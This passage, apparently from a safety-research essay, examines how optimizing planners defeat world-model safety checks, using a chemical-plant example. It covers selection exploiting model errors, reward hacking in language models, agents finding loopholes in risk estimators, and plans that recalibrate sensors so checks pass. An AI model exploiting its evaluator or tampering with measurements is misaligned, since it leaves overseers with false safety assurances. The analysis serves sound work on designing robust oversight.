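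The regressional effect is also weaker when the options share errors. If scale in the pipes made every pressure prediction 1.2 bar too low, the planner couldn't favor a schedule because its pressure was underestimated more than the others'. But every schedule would still run 1.2 bar above its prediction, so less disappointment from selection doesn't mean that the model is more accurate.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior distribution for the real values and a distribution for the errors. Bayes' rule then gives the expected real value of each option conditional on all the estimates, and the company picks the option with the highest expected value. For the plant, this is the formula for $E[V \mid U]$ above, which reduces a predicted margin of 3.5 bar to 1.8 bar.

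If the distributions are right, the disappointment averages zero, because the corrected values account for all the information that the selection used. The correction can also change which schedule is chosen. A schedule with a predicted margin of 3.5 bar and errors of 1 bar has a corrected margin of about 1.8 bar, while one with a predicted margin of 3 bar and errors of 0.5 bar has a corrected margin of 2.4 bar.

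Ben-Haim argues that the main problem with the method is knowing where to get the distributions, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably even more sensitive to the prior under selection. Suppose the plant's engineers believe that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bar when it is really 1 bar. They will shrink predictions by a fifth instead of a half, which leaves an overestimate of 1.1 bar for the best of 100 schedules and 1.6 bar for the best of 10,000. So if the correction is too weak, the remaining overestimate still grows as more schedules are searched.

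The prior matters even more with a pass mark. Suppose schedules with a slow feed have an average real margin of 3 bar, and those with a fast feed have an average of −1 bar. Within each group, the real margins and the errors again have standard deviations of 1 bar. A schedule that only just passes, with a predicted margin of zero, has a 2% chance of being unsafe if its feed is slow and a 76% chance if its feed is fast. To bring the risk down to 1%, the slow schedule would need a predicted margin of 0.3 bar and the fast one 4.3 bar.

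A single safety buffer is therefore too large for some schedules or dangerously small for others, and searching for tonnage moves the planner towards the schedules for which it is too small. The engineers have to correct each prediction for the kind of schedule. A predictor that computed the exact Bayesian posterior, which LawZero trains its system to approximate, would make this correction automatically if its prior was right. But a trained approximation has its own errors, and selection can exaggerate those too.

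### When the errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are an unusually favorable case, because very large ones almost never occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Many financial returns have heavy tails.

The tail of the error distribution affects how much of a high predicted margin is likely to be real. A schedule with a predicted margin 6 bar above average could have 3 bar of extra safety and 3 bar of error, or average safety and 6 bar of error. If the real margin and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 bar, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely. If the error's probability density instead falls with the fourth power of its size, an error of 6 bar is only 16 times rarer than one of 3 bar, while a real margin 3 bar above average is still 90 times rarer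 than an average one. Average safety with 6 bar of error is then more than five times as likely as the even split.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved what happens to the expected true value when the predicted value must exceed a threshold that keeps rising. If the error is independent of the true value and has a tail thinner than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit, as long as the true value itself has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value falls back to the average of an unselected draw. Kwa and colleagues note that a threshold could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions, which is close to a planner with a pass mark. In the heavy-tailed case, an owner who kept making the check stricter would eventually gain no real safety from it.

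El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out cases where the true value lies between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, stricter selection helps up to a point and then stops helping. With power-law errors, the true value rises at first as selection gets stricter, then drops back to the average. Their rough limit for power-law errors suggests that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be harmful. By the same limit, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

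The decline may start too late for testing to reveal it. Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 draws with Student-$t$ errors, which have power-law tails. With the heaviest tails, the true value rose and then fell. With much lighter tails, it was still rising at 512 draws, although theory shows that it must eventually fall. A test with 512 draws therefore can't show that a search through a million will be safe.

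The evidence is mixed on how likely heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues took pools of answers in several subjects from public data and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. But *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a severe failure. When a learned verifier chose among candidates, real performance peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When candidates were checked by executing them, performance kept improving, to 0.83.

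Light tails don't guarantee a good result either, because the theorems also assume that the errors are independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the factor $k$ becomes

$$k = \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 2c}.$$

They show that selection still improves the true value if $V$ varies more than $X$. Otherwise $k$ can be negative. With $\sigma_V^2 = 1$, $\sigma_X^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, $k$ is −0.25, so each extra bar of predicted margin means a quarter of a bar less real margin. The model would have to be very poor, overestimating the margin most on the most dangerous schedules. Scale in the pipes does push the errors in that direction, since it matters most when the tank has the most heat to lose.

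Errors can also be unbiased but more variable for dangerous plans. Gui and colleagues prove that normal errors of this kind can make strong selection worse than choosing at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for normal scores that vary more among incorrect answers than among correct ones. I would therefore worry most about the independence assumption in the plant. Heavy upper tails in the prediction itself matter less there, because no predicted margin can exceed 10 bar and the planner gains nothing from a margin beyond the pass mark.

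### A second check with independent errors

The standard remedy is to choose the plan with one model and evaluate it with another. Let the second model's prediction be $V + Y$, where the error $Y$ averages zero and is independent of both $V$ and $X$. The planner selected for $X$ but not for $Y$, so the second prediction is right on average for the chosen plan. In the table above, the original model predicts a margin of 3.5 bar for the best of 100 schedules, and the second model predicts 1.8 bar.

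The second model can also set a second threshold that plans must meet. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in $n^2$. Selection may invalidate this calculation, depending on how the planner uses the second check.

In the earlier worst case, 0.1% of the schedules that pass the original check are unsafe, and each of these makes more product than any safe schedule. The second check has a 1% chance of passing each unsafe schedule, independently of the others, and passes all the safe ones.

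| Passing schedules drawn | Original check only | Second check sees only the top schedule | Planner goes down its list until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0% | 63% |

If the second check is applied only to the top schedule, and the plant uses its fallback after a rejection, the risk never exceeds 1%, however hard the planner searches. In this worst case, though, the plant spends most of its days on the fallback. If the planner can instead move on to the next schedule after each rejection, the second check becomes part of the search, which then also selects for schedules that the second check wrongly passes.

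Independence is hard to achieve. If $X$ and $Y$ are normal with equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the second model repeats a fraction $\rho$ of the original overestimate. With $\rho = 0.5$, it overestimates the winner of 100 draws by 0.9 bar instead of 1.8. Two models written by different teams may both leave out the scale in the pipes. If scale causes a tenth of the original check's false passes, a second model without scale could let that whole tenth through, however good the rest of its physics is. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which seems more promising because the sensors work in physically different ways.

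Detailed feedback from the second check also lets the planner accumulate false safety margin faster. Suppose a schedule has 100 valve settings that the planner can nudge up or down, none of which affects real safety. Each nudge changes the second model's predicted margin by a random error of about 0.03 bar, and the opposite nudge reverses the sign of that error. If the planner tries 100 random combinations of nudges and keeps the best, it gains about 0.75 bar of false margin. If it instead tests the nudges one at a time and keeps whichever direction looks safer, 100 tests give it about 2.4 bar, even if it can't tell that the gains are false.

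Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, where the answers to earlier questions influence which questions come later. The simplest protection is to keep the assessment separate from the search. Gui and colleagues do this by using one half of their data to choose a limit on the number of draws and the other half to test whether the limit helps.

The plant could also have the second check return only a pass or a fail, and allow at most ten submissions for each schedule it needs. Until a schedule passes, the planner sees only rejections, so it could have written its list of ten in advance. If each unsafe schedule on that list has at most a 1% chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 10%. Over many days, though, the planner also learns which schedules passed, so the owner can no longer treat each new list as independent of the second check's errors.

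## Extremal effects: plans outside the range where the model is accurate

Regressional errors occur among ordinary plans. The extremal effect occurs when a world model is nearly perfect on ordinary plans but badly wrong on unusual ones, and selection favors the unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant define it for cases where the proxy itself takes an extreme value. The plant's planner doesn't select for an extreme predicted margin, but its search for higher tonnage still produces extreme schedules, with hotter tanks and faster feeds than any operator has tried.

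### Model insufficiency and change of regime

The effect has two forms. In one, called model insufficiency, the same law holds everywhere, but the model only approximates it, and the approximation works where people collected data. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a low-degree polynomial fitted in a region where the higher-order terms are too small to notice.

Suppose the heat from the plant's reaction doubles with every 10 °C rise. The engineers have logs only from 60 to 80 °C, and they fit a quadratic curve that is off by at most about 3% in that range. The table gives the heat as a multiple of its value at 70 °C.

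| Peak temperature (°C) | Predicted heat | Real heat |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 110 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

If the cooling system can remove at most 10 units of heat, the tank becomes unsafe at about 103 °C. The model's limit is about 117 °C, so every schedule that peaks between those temperatures is a false pass.

The other form is a change of regime, where a different law holds outside the familiar region. Suppose the engineers replace their quadratic with the correct doubling law, but above 95 °C the product starts to decompose and give off gas. A schedule that peaks at 96 °C would be a false pass. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

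A faulty measurement can have the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. If the plant's pressure gauge stops at 9.5 bar, a model trained on its readings may never predict 10 bar, in which case every schedule will pass the check.

The two forms call for different precautions. An insufficient model can be detected with more precise data from the familiar range, because the quadratic's 3% errors already occur there. But no amount of data from below 95 °C would show that the product decomposes above that temperature.

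### More search, worse plans

Garrabrant's essay illustrates the extremal effect with two correlated variables. Suppose the proxy $U$ and the true value $V$ are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only draws inside the disc $U^2 + V^2 \le R^2$ are kept. The correlation describes typical draws, but the disc limits which values are possible.

With a correlation of 0.8 and $R = 3$, the circle removes fewer than 3% of the draws. The table gives the median of the highest $U$ among the draws and the average $V$ at that median.

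| Draws | Winner's $U$ | Winner's $V$ | Winner's $V$ without the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

Up to about 100 draws, more search improves both variables. After that the winner is close to the circle, where $V^2$ can't exceed $9 - U^2$, so a higher $U$ lowers the maximum possible $V$. At the far edge $U$ is 3 and $V$ has to be 0, which is the average $V$ of a random draw.

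The last column shows the ordinary regressional case, where the winner is overrated but keeps getting better with more draws. Inside the disc, the winner of a million draws is more overrated than the winner of ten, and it is also worse. The two cases don't always differ this way, since *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that further optimization also lowers the true goal when the errors have heavy enough tails.

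The same reversal can occur with only three options. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system produces one answer with a real quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and another with a real quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48, each with probability 49%. The third answer, with probability 2%, has a real quality of 0.4 but the highest score, 0.64. Submitting the top-scoring of five draws raises the average quality from 0.74, the average for a single draw, to 0.84. With 100 draws it falls to 0.47, because the draws probably include the rare answer.

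In the plant, the harm can be sudden. Suppose the planner starts from a schedule that peaks at 80 °C and raises the peak by one degree a day, since hotter runs make more product and still pass the check. If the check uses the quadratic model, the schedules are safe for the first 23 days. On day 24 the tank reaches 104 °C and releases more heat than the cooling can remove.

### Why the planner needs no knowledge of the errors

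As in the earlier examples, this planner uses only tonnages and pass marks, so hiding the model's equations and record of mistakes from the planner would not prevent the failure.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in language models trained against a learned score. Strong optimization leads the models to produce kinds of outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

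But a search may not reach the bad region. Suppose the planner draws schedules whose peak temperatures average 70 °C, with a standard deviation of 10 °C. About one schedule in 2,200 then goes above 103 °C, and 10,000 draws have a 99% chance of including one. If the standard deviation is 5 °C, even a billion draws have less than a 2% chance. The amount of search that is safe therefore depends heavily on the proposal distribution. This is why quantilizers, which stay close to a trusted distribution, help more against extremal errors than against regressional ones.

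The search would also stay out of the bad region if heat spoiled the product, since the planner wants tonnage.

### Caution instead of accuracy

A model can be conservative where it can't be accurate, which is the idea behind a sound overapproximation. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be true without giving the exact temperature, and it may be enough for the safety specification.

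For the plant, suppose chemists can show that the reaction's heat never doubles within less than 7 °C. Starting from the measured value of 2 at 80 °C, the heat at temperature $T$ is then at most

$$2 \times 2^{(T-80)/7}.$$

The bound reaches the cooling limit of 10 at about 96 °C. A check based on it rejects the safe schedules between 96 and 103 °C, but it never passes an unsafe one, however hard the planner searches.

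But if the product decomposes above 95 °C, the bound isn't sound, and a schedule that peaks just under 96 °C passes the check. The engineers could guard against reactions nobody has thought of by treating any outcome as possible once the temperature exceeds 80 °C. The check would then reject every hotter schedule, and the planner could never find a better way to run the plant above 80 °C.

Ammann accepts that a safety check may rule out some useful things. One proposed check for dangerous viruses compares each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and clears the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This check would also forbid some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

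Ammann also wants a runtime monitor, which compares measurements with the model's predictions while a plan is running and switches to a more conservative policy when they diverge. This could help a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers trained it in a simulation that imitates the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how wrong that approximation can be, but a monitor could detect when the real ball moves differently from the simulated one.

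A monitor would catch the quadratic model's error in time. At 85 °C the reaction already releases about 5% more heat than the model predicts, so a monitor with a 5% threshold would trigger almost 20 degrees before the tank became unsafe. Decomposition above 95 °C might give no such warning. The measurements would match the doubling law until the gas started to form, and by then full cooling might no longer be enough.

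Some designs therefore let the main controller continue only while a simple backup could still bring the system back to safety. Ammann points out that the check then has to look only a couple of steps ahead. This makes prediction easier, but the check still depends on predicting what the backup can handle. If the model leaves out decomposition, its predictions will be too optimistic about both the backup and the schedule.

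A researcher who had attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI framework took shape replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The researcher welcomed runtime monitoring but called it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That last point seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and a monitor tests that condition.

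### The price of caution

In a 2024 online discussion of the framework, a critic argued that caution gains very little, using the example of software with a zero-day, a security flaw that its maintainers don't yet know about. The critic reasoned that a cautious model has to forbid all code unless it can tell code that exploits such a flaw from safe code, which probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI it is checking has.

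The plant can partly avoid this dilemma because it can use a familiar schedule on most days. An AI that writes software can't rely on familiar programs in the same way, since almost every program it writes is new.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the framework, answered that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce, so it doesn't have to predict the world as well as the AI does. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modeling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. A specification such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer" might also need only a narrow model.

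The critic objected that a narrow variable can depend on almost anything through a long chain of events, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting everything else. Skalse conceded that some complex safety properties would need a very smart model, but expected that people could often factor out most of the complexity.

Both seem right, but about different cases. Tank pressure depends on the heat, the gas and the volume inside the tank, so even a strange schedule can affect it in only a few ways. Software is harder to model because a single instruction can change what every later instruction does. A hardware barrier that limits what the software can reach would help, since the model would then need to cover the barrier instead of every program behind it. Ammann makes a similar distinction, recommending the approach for fields with solid science and little chaotic behavior, such as electricity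 grids, but not for chatbots.

A model that captures the real mechanism can remain accurate far outside its data, as long as the mechanism doesn't change. Skalse also gave the example of chess. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, and they still apply in positions that nobody has ever reached. A verifier could use a learned model of the rules to prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. The plant's doubling law also remains correct at 104 °C, even though the logs stop at 80 °C.

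Even so, Skalse acknowledged that the learned rules would probably contain some errors and that the chess program might target them. The proposed measurement estimates the fraction of positions the model gets wrong, which is an average rather than a bound for every position.

### Whether Bayesian methods recognize unfamiliar situations

A less restrictive rule would forbid only the plans about which the model is uncertain. This requires a model whose uncertainty is high outside the range where it is accurate, and the 2024 exchange also covered whether Bayesian methods provide one.

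Skalse argued that ordinary machine learning keeps a single hypothesis at a time, whereas a Bayesian method keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data. For example, if the training photos of two types of tank were taken at different times of day, an image classifier meant to tell the types apart might learn to tell day from night instead. A method that kept both explanations would be uncertain about a photo of one type taken at the other type's time of day.

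The plant's logs give a similar case. The quadratic and the doubling law both fit the data from 60 to 80 °C to within a few percent. At 110 °C they differ by a factor of two, so someone who checked a plan against both would see that neither could be trusted there.

The critic doubted that this would work much better than existing methods. A Bayesian model's uncertainty depends on its prior. If the prior resembles what neural networks learn anyway, the result should resemble an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions people compare. The critic also asked how a system that deferred to a million models could act.

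Skalse replied that ensembles don't seem to help much in practice, and that many hypotheses can agree on what matters. For example, we can be almost certain that a randomly chosen building has a door, even if we can't guess its floor plan. Skalse largely agreed about the prior, though. A Bayesian method and a large enough ensemble should behave alike if they have the same prior, so any advantage would have to come from something else, perhaps less computation, stronger proofs or a prior that people can read and edit. Skalse described these as reasons to explore the approach rather than evidence that it works.

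The objection about the prior seems decisive for changes of regime. If none of the hypotheses includes the decomposition above 95 °C, they may all agree about a schedule that peaks at 96 °C, and the check will then give a wrong result with high confidence. Disagreement among the hypotheses reveals that a plan is outside the range where the model is accurate only if at least one of them predicts what is different there.

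### A Bayesian bound that survives optimization

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a bound on the probability of harm. They compare the check to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the correct member. If the check instead uses the highest risk that any plausible member predicts, the true risk can't exceed that estimate.

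We still have to keep the correct theory among the plausible ones. Let $w_0$ be its prior probability and $w_t$ its posterior probability after $t$ observations. If the correct theory generated the data, $1/w_t$ doesn't increase on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the correct theory never falls below $\delta w_0$.

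The check therefore chooses a cut-off $\alpha$ below $\delta w_0$ and consults a set $I$ that includes every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{correct theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I}\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{theory } i)$$

for every plan $x$ and at every time.

The bound covers every plan at once, so it also holds for a plan that an optimizer has picked. $\delta$ is the probability that misleading data push the correct theory out of the set. It doesn't grow with the number of plans the planner tries, unlike the failure rate of separate 95% bounds for 10,000 schedules. The data don't have to be independent, so the planner's earlier choices can influence them. But in the example that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give, each theory must then also describe how the agent chose its past actions.

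One of the bound's two strong assumptions is that the correct theory is in the original collection with a prior above zero. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, using a fair coin and two theories, one that favors heads and one that favors tails. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If every theory of the plant leaves out decomposition, even the most pessimistic of them can underestimate the risk at 96 °C.

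The other assumption is that the check calculates the posteriors exactly. In practice a neural network would have to approximate them, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem to ensure that the agent hasn't "learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". LawZero's newer design has the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare its network's quick predictions to human intuition, which can be brittle in unfamiliar situations, and add a slower stage that proposes intermediate explanations and averages over them. This may improve the approximation, but it doesn't restore a bound that holds for every plan.

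Caution can also rule out good plans. If the correct theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the owner accepts a 1% chance that the bound fails, the check must consider theories with posteriors as low as 1 in 100,000. One strange theory that predicts an explosion can then make the check reject a good schedule.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues showed this trade-off in a small simulation. Their agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. As in the plant, the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. With a low cut-off $\alpha$, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when the cut-off was close to 1, because the check rejected few actions.

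At high cut-offs, the check still overestimated the risk more often than the theory required. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose real explosion risk was 50%, so the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions. The agent also wasn't a strong optimizer, because it chose actions partly at random. A planner that always took the most rewarding action that passed the check would have been a harder test.

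### Leaving the first attempt to a mentor

An AI might lose less by being cautious if a trusted person or system could explore on its behalf. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a large negative reward, $-L$, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a lot. A mentor takes over if the agent's best option has an expected value of $-1$ or less.

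The mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can discover good strategies it would have been too cautious to try. The probability that a takeover starts at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

To prove safety, they measure how new a moment is by the length of the shortest program that could read the history so far and stop at exactly that moment. They prove that an event with a simple enough description never happens for the first time while the agent is optimizing, so a mentor has to cause it first. For example, "the first time the tank passes 90 °C" needs only a short program, so the agent won't run the tank above 90 °C unless a mentor has already done so.

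This agent doesn't need a list of possible chemical accidents, which makes it attractive when the regime changes. But the proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and it concerns an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly. The proof also covers only novelty that is simple to describe. An unprecedented combination of 40 ordinary valve settings might need too long a program to count as new. An operator who heats the tank to 96 °C for the first time needs another way to know whether the product will decompose.

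## Causal effects: plans that change what the model describes

An unsafe plan may pass the check even when the world model matches every day in the logs and the planner stays within the range they cover. The logs show how the plant behaved when people ran it in their own way, and some of those patterns may no longer hold once a planner sets the valves.

### Selecting a day and changing a day

Suppose one batch of raw material in five is unusually reactive. The plant's operators recognize these batches by smell and open the cooling valve to 80% instead of the usual 40%. Nobody records the smell. The peak pressure depends on both the batch and the valve:

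| Batch | Valve at 40% | Valve at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 bar | 6 bar |
| Reactive | 11 bar | 9 bar |

The logs contain only ordinary batches at 40% and reactive batches at 80%. A model that learns from them will predict 8 bar at 40% and 9 bar at 80%, as if more cooling raised the pressure. These predictions are correct for every logged day. The planner's objective favors a hot tank, so the planner sets the valve to 40% every day. Each schedule passes the check with a predicted peak of 8 bar, but on one day in five the tank reaches 11 bar.

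In the logs, the probability of exceeding 10 bar given that the valve was at 40%, written $P(p > 10 \mid v = 40)$, is zero. If somebody sets the valve to 40% regardless of the batch, the probability, written $P(p > 10 \mid \mathrm{do}(v = 40))$, is 20%.

Garrabrant's test for a causal effect is whether the failure disappears when people only sample cases with a high proxy value, instead of acting to produce them. The failure disappears here, because an inspector who picks logged days with the valve at 40% will find only safe days, however many days the log contains.

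Comparing schedules inside the world model is selection, since a computer can rank a million of them without moving a valve. Carrying out the chosen schedule is an intervention, so a causal effect can't appear during the search. Testing the model on more old logs won't reveal it either.

Mistakes about causes can also matter under pure selection, but they then look like the effects in earlier sections. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this would probably look much like the regressional effect in its experiments.

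### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal effects according to which variable the regulator changes. In the plant, the owner is the regulator and carries out the schedule, so the schedule's effects count as the result of the regulator's own actions, even though a planner wrote it.

A plan can remove the correlation between a proxy and a goal by acting on a cause they share. In the plant's logs, faster feeding raises both the temperature and the pressure. If the feed rate accounts for four-fifths of the variation in each, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other, their correlation is 0.8. Suppose a schedule holds the feed steady at a high rate, with a safeguard that cuts the feed if the temperature passes 85 °C. The schedule passes the check because nearly every dangerous rise in pressure in the logs came with a rise in temperature.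 But with a constant feed, the correlation drops to zero. An impurity that gives off gas without heat can then raise the pressure without triggering the safeguard. The steady feed may still make the tank safer overall, but the temperature no longer helps predict the remaining danger.

A plan can also act on an intermediary that links the goal to the proxy. The tank's pressure reaches the gauge through a thin pipe. Suppose a schedule closes a valve on this pipe during fast feeding to keep product from clogging the pipe. The gauge then keeps showing the trapped pressure, perhaps 8.5 bar, whatever happens in the tank. If the schedule relies on the gauge to trigger extra cooling at 9.5 bar, that cooling never starts.

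Finally, a plan can change the metric itself. Suppose the safety specification requires the gauge to read below 10 bar, and a schedule recalibrates the gauge to read 1.5 bar too low before increasing the feed rate. Even if the world model correctly predicts a real peak of 10.7 bar and a reading of 9.2, the schedule passes because the specification limits only the reading. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses sensor tampering as its main example of what can go wrong when an AI system plans using predicted sensor readings.

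The plant can block this plan by stating the specification in terms of the tank's real pressure, as it originally did. But the model still takes its starting pressure from the gauge. If Monday's schedule recalibrates the gauge for any reason, Tuesday's check starts from a pressure 1.5 bar too low, and a schedule with a predicted peak of 9.2 bar could reach 10.7. So the check has to cover what a plan does to the instruments as well as to the tank.

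Instruments at real plants have given dangerously wrong readings with no AI planner involved. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people. According to IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, the liquid in a tower had reached 30 meters, fifteen times its normal level, while the instrument showed 2.64 meters and falling.

### Windmills and scaled pipes

Acting on a correct model can make it wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when there is no uncertainty and the regulator correctly understands how the variables are related.

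Suppose each windmill slows the wind across the site by 0.5% of its original speed. Power grows with the cube of wind speed. The table gives power as a multiple of what one windmill would produce in undisturbed wind.

| Windmills | Predicted power | Real power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

Beyond 50 windmills, each new one lowers the total, although the model predicts that it will help.

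The scale in the plant's cooling pipes could have formed in a similar way. The engineers inspected clean pipes and modeled them accurately. The planner then chose hot schedules, which heated the cooling water and left scale in the pipes. If each hot day adds 0.02 bar to the gap between predicted and real pressure, a schedule with a predicted peak of 9.2 bar will reach the 10-bar limit after 40 hot days.

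The planner ranked schedules only by tonnage, so nothing in its objective favored fouling the pipes. The model was accurate when the planner started, so the choice of schedule did not depend on errors in the model.

A system can even spoil a measurement to its own disadvantage. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) simulates a dog that wants to walk in the sun and has a barometer to help it decide when to go out. Pressing a button makes the barometer read high but doesn't affect the weather.

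Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each without showing them the real air pressure. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button when the reading was low, then go out without a coat. A2C never adopted this strategy, and its average reward was 4.15, against 2.05 for DQN. DQN learns from stored past experience, which Ashton suggests mixed real high readings with ones the button had produced. When Ashton made the air pressure visible, DQN found the best strategy every time.

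### What more search adds

A single plan can cause this kind of failure without any selection. If the planner writes only one schedule, and that schedule recalibrates the gauge by 1.5 bar, the reading will be 1.5 bar too low. The error would be the same if the schedule were the best of 10,000. A regressional overestimate, by contrast, grows as the planner draws more schedules to choose from.

A wider search finds more plans that act on the world in harmful ways. Suppose the specification refers to the gauge, and one passing schedule in 5,000 recalibrates it. The recalibrating schedules make the most product because they can feed faster and still pass. A planner that draws one passing schedule has a 0.02% chance of choosing one. With 1,000 draws the chance is 18%, and with 10,000 it is 86%. The planner might also find a schedule that recalibrates the gauge by 3 bar and can feed even faster.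 The error then grows as the search widens, but only up to the largest adjustment the gauge allows.

The owner can let schedules control only the feed, the heating and the cooling valve. Then no schedule can recalibrate the gauge, so the owner doesn't have to limit the search to prevent that. This restriction doesn't protect the cooling pipes, because ordinary hot schedules can foul them.

### Why more logs don't help

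Hidden common causes, like the smell of the reactive batches, are a known problem for learned world models. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) prove a lower bound on the error of a model that learns only from observation. Even with unlimited logs, the model's average squared error under an intervention is at least the squared gap between its prediction and the true average outcome under that intervention.

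In the plant, the model predicts 8 bar with the valve at 40%, but when somebody sets the valve there, the true average is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 11 = 8.6$ bar. The squared gap is 0.36. The average also understates the danger, because the prediction is 3 bar too low one day in five and right the rest of the time.

Song and Cai also ran a simulation in which they increased the strength of a hidden common cause. The squared error of the observational model rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed near 0.040.

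In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that ignoring causal structure can make a proxy diverge from the true goal. They described three causal structures where this can happen, including the classic case of a hidden common cause.

This error is hard to notice. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, point out that planning requires predicting what an action would cause, whereas a world model usually learns what came next in the logs. A model can attribute an outcome to the wrong variable and still predict the logs well. Some work on planning assumes that the problem doesn't arise. For example, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which studies planning with generated videos, assumes the standard conditions under which predicting from the data is the same as predicting the effect of an intervention.

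Resani and Shi's remedy is to save a simulator's complete state and run it twice from there, once with the action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. The model then learns to predict the difference between the two runs. In a simulated block-pushing task, this reduced the error in the predicted effect on the block by 13.5%, compared with training on the same runs without pairing them. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A real tank can't do this, and a simulator of the plant would help only if its designers already knew about the reactive batches.

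### Causal world models and missing variables

The obvious fix is to use a causal world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues already do at Levels 2 and 3 with probabilistic causal models. A causal model of the plant would compute the effect of setting the valve by deleting the link from batch to valve and keeping the links from batch and valve to pressure. It would then predict a 20% chance that the pressure exceeds 10 bar with the valve at 40%, and the schedule would fail the check.

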